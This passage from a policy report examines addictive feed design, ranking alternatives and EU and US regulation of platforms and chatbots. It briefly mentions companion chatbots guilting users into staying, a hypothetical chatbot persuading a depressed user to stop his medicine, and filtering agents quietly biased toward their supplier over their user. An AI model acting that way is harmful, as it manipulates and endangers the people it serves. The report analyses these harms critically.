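| TikTok's daily limit reminder, on by default | 77–91% |
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | About 1.5% |
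| TikTok's sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |
| Instagram's break reminders | 0.4% of teenagers |
| Instagram's parental supervision | 0.38% of young American users |

Few people used most of these tools, but many wanted something like them. In TikTok's research, between 20% and 59% of users asked for more ways to manage their time, and only 37% knew about the existing ones. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. Before launching its break reminders, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use them and that they would have no real effect on time spent or revenue.

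The daily reminder reached most users because TikTok had switched it on for them, but reminders are easy to dismiss. One internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of TikTok's "take a break" videos.

TikTok also limited how well its tools could work. A senior executive was willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent among groups such as minors and excessive users, and product teams had to check the tools against that figure. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent about four hours a day or more in the app, so a 5% cut would be roughly 12 minutes a day. In one A/B test, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. In another test, described in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok and reported by NPR in 2024, average use fell only from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

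The plaintiffs chose most of these documents to support their case. Many have no date, and some describe earlier versions of the tools. The companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. Still, the usage figures come from the companies themselves and suggest that an optional tool deep in a settings menu will help very few people.

A company could instead switch on a firm limit for everyone and let adults switch it off. Adults would have as much choice as they do now, but the company would probably lose viewing time, which the 5% figure was meant to protect. The company could also stop sending notifications at night. An internal Instagram presentation found that a third of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with a notification. TikTok already stops them at 9 p.m. for users aged 13 to 15 and at 10 p.m. for those aged 16 and 17. It has tested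 how such restrictions affect the business, but the documents released so far don't include the results.

### Ranking by what people value

To change what people see, a company has to change the score that ranks each video. It could ask a random sample of viewers, a day after they see a video, whether it was worth watching. It would then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and add that prediction to the score.

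Suppose a viewer would watch a clip of a quarrel for 40 seconds and a cooking video for 25 seconds. There is a 30% chance that she would later say in a survey that the quarrel was worth watching, and an 80% chance that she would say so of the cooking video. The cooking video comes first only if the company counts a "yes" as worth more than 30 seconds of watching. At a lower value, the quarrel comes first, as it would without the survey.

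In 2020, according to The New York Times, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model to recognise such posts and pushed them down the feed. People saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The company then tested and adopted a weaker version, which left more of these posts in the feed but did not reduce visits.

Internal documents that Chapman and Steinberg quote show how poorly an engagement score can reflect what people mean. Mark Zuckerberg had suggested the angry reaction as a reasonable way for users to show they disliked a post. But according to one document, the ranking system gave it four times the weight of a "like" when deciding whether to show someone more posts like it.

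Changes that reduce engagement at first don't always reduce it in the long run. Facebook's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications initially reduced their visits, but that over a longer period people used the app more and were happier with it. A company that stopped the test after two weeks would have rejected the change. ByteDance's advert tests also suggest that the loss of engagement can be small, because adding a quality score barely reduced predicted clicks.

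Survey-based ranking should help most with overuse, because it demotes videos that people regret watching. It would help less with changed preferences. By June, Nina would say in the survey that the clips humiliating her opponents were worth watching, and the company would keep showing them to her. The company could instead ask her in January what she wanted to see for the rest of the year. Her answer would be different, but following it might stop her from discovering anything new.

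### Approval across political divides

Another approach, often called bridging, favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses it for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers write under misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the software tries to explain their ratings with an equation of this form:

$$\text{rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

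Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ measures how generous rater $u$ is. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the rater's political outlook matches the slant of note $n$. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the approval the note earns from people of every outlook. X generally shows a note if $i_n$ reaches about 0.4.

Suppose four-fifths of the raters are on the left ($f_u = 1$), the rest are on the right ($f_u = -1$), all are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.3. One note gets a rating of 1 from everyone on the left and 0 from everyone on the right, while another gets 0.75 from both sides. The first has the higher average, 0.8, but in the equation most of its success comes from its slant ($f_n = 0.5$), and its $i_n$ is only 0.2. The second note has no slant and an $i_n$ of 0.45, so X shows that one.

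Slaughter and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) found that posts received about 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared on them. Most notes never appear because too few people on both sides rate them highly. Nobody knows whether the same scoring method would work as well for a whole feed. The nearest evidence comes from the re-ranking experiments on X and other platforms, where less hostile feeds made people feel slightly warmer towards their opponents and hardly changed how long they spent on the platform.

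Bridging can also hide things people ought to hear. In 1955, a post calling for an end to racial segregation would have scored badly among white Southerners. A company that used bridging for everything would tend to favour views that were already widely acceptable. Bridging is probably safer for corrections, or for choosing among several posts about the same event, than for deciding which complaints deserve attention.

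### Letting users choose the ranking

A company could avoid some of these judgements by letting users choose how it ranks their feeds. The DSA already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use a profile of the user. But companies can make that feed inconvenient to use. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to stop switching people back to its personalised feeds after they had chosen another feed.

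Alternatives to engagement ranking have drawbacks too. A chronological feed removes the engagement score without replacing it with anything better. In Meta's 2020 experiment, it cut the time people spent on its platforms but showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources. Bluesky instead lets anyone, such as a newspaper or a gardening club, publish a ranking method that other users can adopt.

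Smaller controls have had little effect. Loupia (2026) reported in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses "not interested" on one. Chapman and Steinberg report that only 0.029% of Instagram users used that app's version of the button over about six months. This may be a misprint for 2.9%, because the same source gives 0.0038% for parental controls, which looks like the 0.38% in the table above written as a fraction with a percent sign mistakenly added. With either figure, nearly all users left the button unused and the system learned from what they watched.

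### AI agents that filter the feed

A personal AI agent could read a user's feed and pass on only what the user wants to see. Someone might ask it to show news from friends and about football, and to leave out posts of politicians being humiliated. Researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds, which suggests that this is technically possible, at least on a computer.

*Agentic AI* draws on the history of ad blockers, which also filter pages on a user's behalf, for clues about what would happen next. By one estimate, Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. Its maker had already begun to let through adverts that met its standards, and charged larger advertisers for this. In 2019 Google announced a change to Chrome extensions. Older extensions could inspect and block each request as a page loaded, but new ones have to give the browser a limited list of rules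 in advance. Google cited security and speed and did not ban ad blockers, but blockers on Chrome became less capable, and people who want the full version have to use another browser.

A platform could restrict feed-filtering agents in the same way. Most people also scroll in phone apps, where a filter has even less access than in a browser. But a platform that blocks these agents may lose users. When *Forbes*'s website shut out visitors who used ad blockers, engagement fell, most among less loyal readers.

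The agent might also serve someone other than its user. The company that supplies it could bias which posts it lets through, and the user would never see the ones it removed. Many agents connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in 2024. An industry foundation now manages the standard, and its governing board is made up of platform providers, with no formal role for groups that represent users. An agent that learned from what its user read, instead of from what she told it, could also drift along with her tastes, as the feed does.

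### Europe's rules on addictive design

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies most strictly to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024 TikTok withdrew an EU scheme that gave users points for watching and liking videos, after the European Commission opened a case against the company under the DSA.

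That scheme was an addition that TikTok could drop without changing the app itself. The Commission's later cases concern the basic design:

- In February 2026 it found that TikTok's endless supply of new videos could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".
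- In July it found that Facebook and Instagram were also in breach, and told Meta to change their addictive features, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) describes.
- In November it turned to the way TikTok's main feed can lead people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. TikTok has rejected these findings too.

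The Commission issued all three as preliminary findings, which the companies can contest before it decides on a fine. For TikTok, a 6% fine could be about $11 billion if its parent company met its reported 2025 sales target of $186 billion.

Removing a feature may well reduce overuse. In a University of Chicago experiment with 76 Netflix users, people watched less each day after they turned autoplay off. But a company that has to turn off endless scrolling can keep training its ranking system on watch time. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues that lasting change needs clear, binding rules. The November case comes closer to this because it concerns what the ranking system learns to show, but only where the result could harm people's mental health, so it may not help Nina, who is in good health.

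Two proposed EU laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, would add to the DSA. They are the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would apply a year after entering into force, but the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

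The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it covers every business with an online interface, not just large platforms. A less noticeable clause, which may be as important, would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law has mostly protected people from being tricked into buying things, and this clause would make clear that it also covers tricks that keep them using a service.

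The proposal would also let people switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. TikTok's figures support her, as they suggest that perhaps one user in fifty will find the switch if the features are on by default. The benefit of the switch will therefore depend heavily on its default setting. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole law could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time. That is about €30 for each EU resident.

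### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if three further conditions hold. The technique must noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, it must distort their behaviour, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

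The ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. The law's definition of manipulation is therefore broader in that respect than definitions that require intent, but much narrower in others. Nina might struggle to identify a single decision that the app caused, because her tastes changed over hundreds of clips. She would also have to show significant harm. Harms that build up over time can count, but her new enjoyment of political insults and cooler relationship with her brother-in-law probably wouldn't be enough.

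A companion chatbot that persuaded a depressed user to stop taking his medicine would be a clearer case. The threshold also protects ordinary advertising, which the Act's introduction says is not in itself harmful manipulation if it is lawful. A lower threshold might cover Nina's feed, but it might also cover charity appeals.

### American lawsuits and state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of these rules, so much of the pressure on companies comes from courts. Chapman and Steinberg describe hundreds of claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, including claims by more than 40 state attorneys general. Snap and TikTok settled the first of the coordinated California cases just before its trial in January 2026. Two months later, the Los Angeles jury that found Meta and Google negligent became the first to decide such a case.

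The plaintiffs mostly challenge the design of the products, because Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. A jury can compensate a teenager for an injury, and the threat of many such verdicts may persuade companies to change their designs. But a change in which videos an adult enjoys is not an injury that a jury can compensate.

Several states and the EU have passed narrower rules:

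| Rule | Position | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York bar feeds based on a user's data for under-18s, unless a parent agrees | An appeals court let most of California's law stand in September 2025; New York's starts 180 days after the attorney general finishes the rules | Adults, and videos the company makes itself |
| California requires companion chatbots to handle talk of suicide safely and to remind minors to take breaks | In force since January 2026 | Pressure on adults to keep talking |
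| Washington State restricts chatbots from using guilt or loneliness to keep minors talking | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Adults |
| The EU requires labels on political adverts and limits how advertisers target them | In force since October 2025 | Unpaid posts, feed ranking and chatbot answers |
| The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI content | Due from August 2026, though the Commission proposed more time for generators already on sale | Labels don't reveal what the system was trained to maximise |

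An earlier version of California's chatbot law would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed those restrictions. Washington's law covers several of the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. It may not cover the most effective one, hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to say, because that tactic doesn't involve guilt or loneliness.

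Labels are easier to justify than bans because they leave people free to watch what they like, but their effect is limited. Warning people that a writing assistant was biased, for example, did not stop their opinions from shifting. A "made with AI" label also leaves out the fact Nina most needs to know, that the system chose the clip to lengthen her next visit.

### Rules written for feeds

California and New York define an addictive feed as one that recommends media "generated or shared by users". This was a natural definition for laws about Instagram and TikTok. But if a company's own system made the videos, as Kuaishou's does for adverts, the feed might fall outside the definition, even if it held children's attention better than users' videos.

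The DSA is similarly hard to apply to chatbots. Its strictest rules cover search engines and platforms that spread content to the public, so they probably don't cover a private conversation with a companion chatbot. The proposed Digital Fairness Act could cover companion apps because it would apply to any business with an online interface. But courts would have to decide whether a chatbot's message urging the user to stay is part of the interface or only part of the conversation.

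Generated content could also make companies easier to sue. Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people post, so it is a weaker defence when the company's own model writes the reply or makes the video. American courts have not settled whether it applies, and the answer may differ for a video that a user requested in detail and one that the system made unprompted.

### Free speech, and who enforces the rules

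In the United States, many of these rules may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this is also true of a feed that responds only to how users behave. The more a company relies on watch time to rank posts, the harder it may be to argue that the resulting feed is its own speech.

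Courts are more likely to strike down rules about the content itself. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. The law is less clear for chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech. A law that limits night-time notifications for everybody is more likely to survive in court than one that requires less outrage in content, because it applies regardless of what anyone says.

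The distinction also matters in countries with weaker protection for speech. A government that can order a company to show less "divisive" content can use that order against criticism of itself. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to the list of banned designs without a full legislative process, and investigate and fine companies itself. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the list because companies invent new tricks faster than legislators can pass laws. That power seems reasonably safe while the list contains things like hidden cancel buttons, but it would be much less safe if "manipulative" came to include persuasive political messages.

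These laws also restrain governments less than companies. The Digital Fairness Act covers traders, so a ministry using AI to win support for its own policies would generally fall outside it. The AI Act's manipulation ban applies to public bodies, but not to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A ruling group like the one in Kunievsky's model could therefore support strict limits on commercial persuasion while keeping its own persuasion tools.

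### The step that no rule addresses

No current measure directly addresses the second step, a lasting change in what people want. Time limits and bans on endless scrolling deal with overuse. Rules on political advertising cover some persuasion, and the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate. The AI Act's ban could apply to a changed preference only if that preference led to a significantly harmful decision. A company that slowly made millions of adults want more outrage, without making them ill or deceiving them, would probably break none of these rules.

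Lawmakers could start by requiring companies to test whether engagement-optimised content changes people's preferences and political attitudes. A large platform could give a random group of consenting users a feed with no engagement score for a year. An independent body would ask these users and a comparison group what they enjoy, how they want to spend their time and what they think of their political opponents, and again some months after the year ended. Companies already run long A/B tests, so the main extra burdens would be running the surveys and losing some viewing time.

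The DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but existing records can't replace such a trial because they show what people watched, not whether their tastes changed. The mathematical penalties on preference shift would go further than measurement, but someone would first have to choose which of a person's preferences to protect. A duty to measure and publish the changes wouldn't require that choice, and would at least let people like Nina see what had happened to others who used the same feed.
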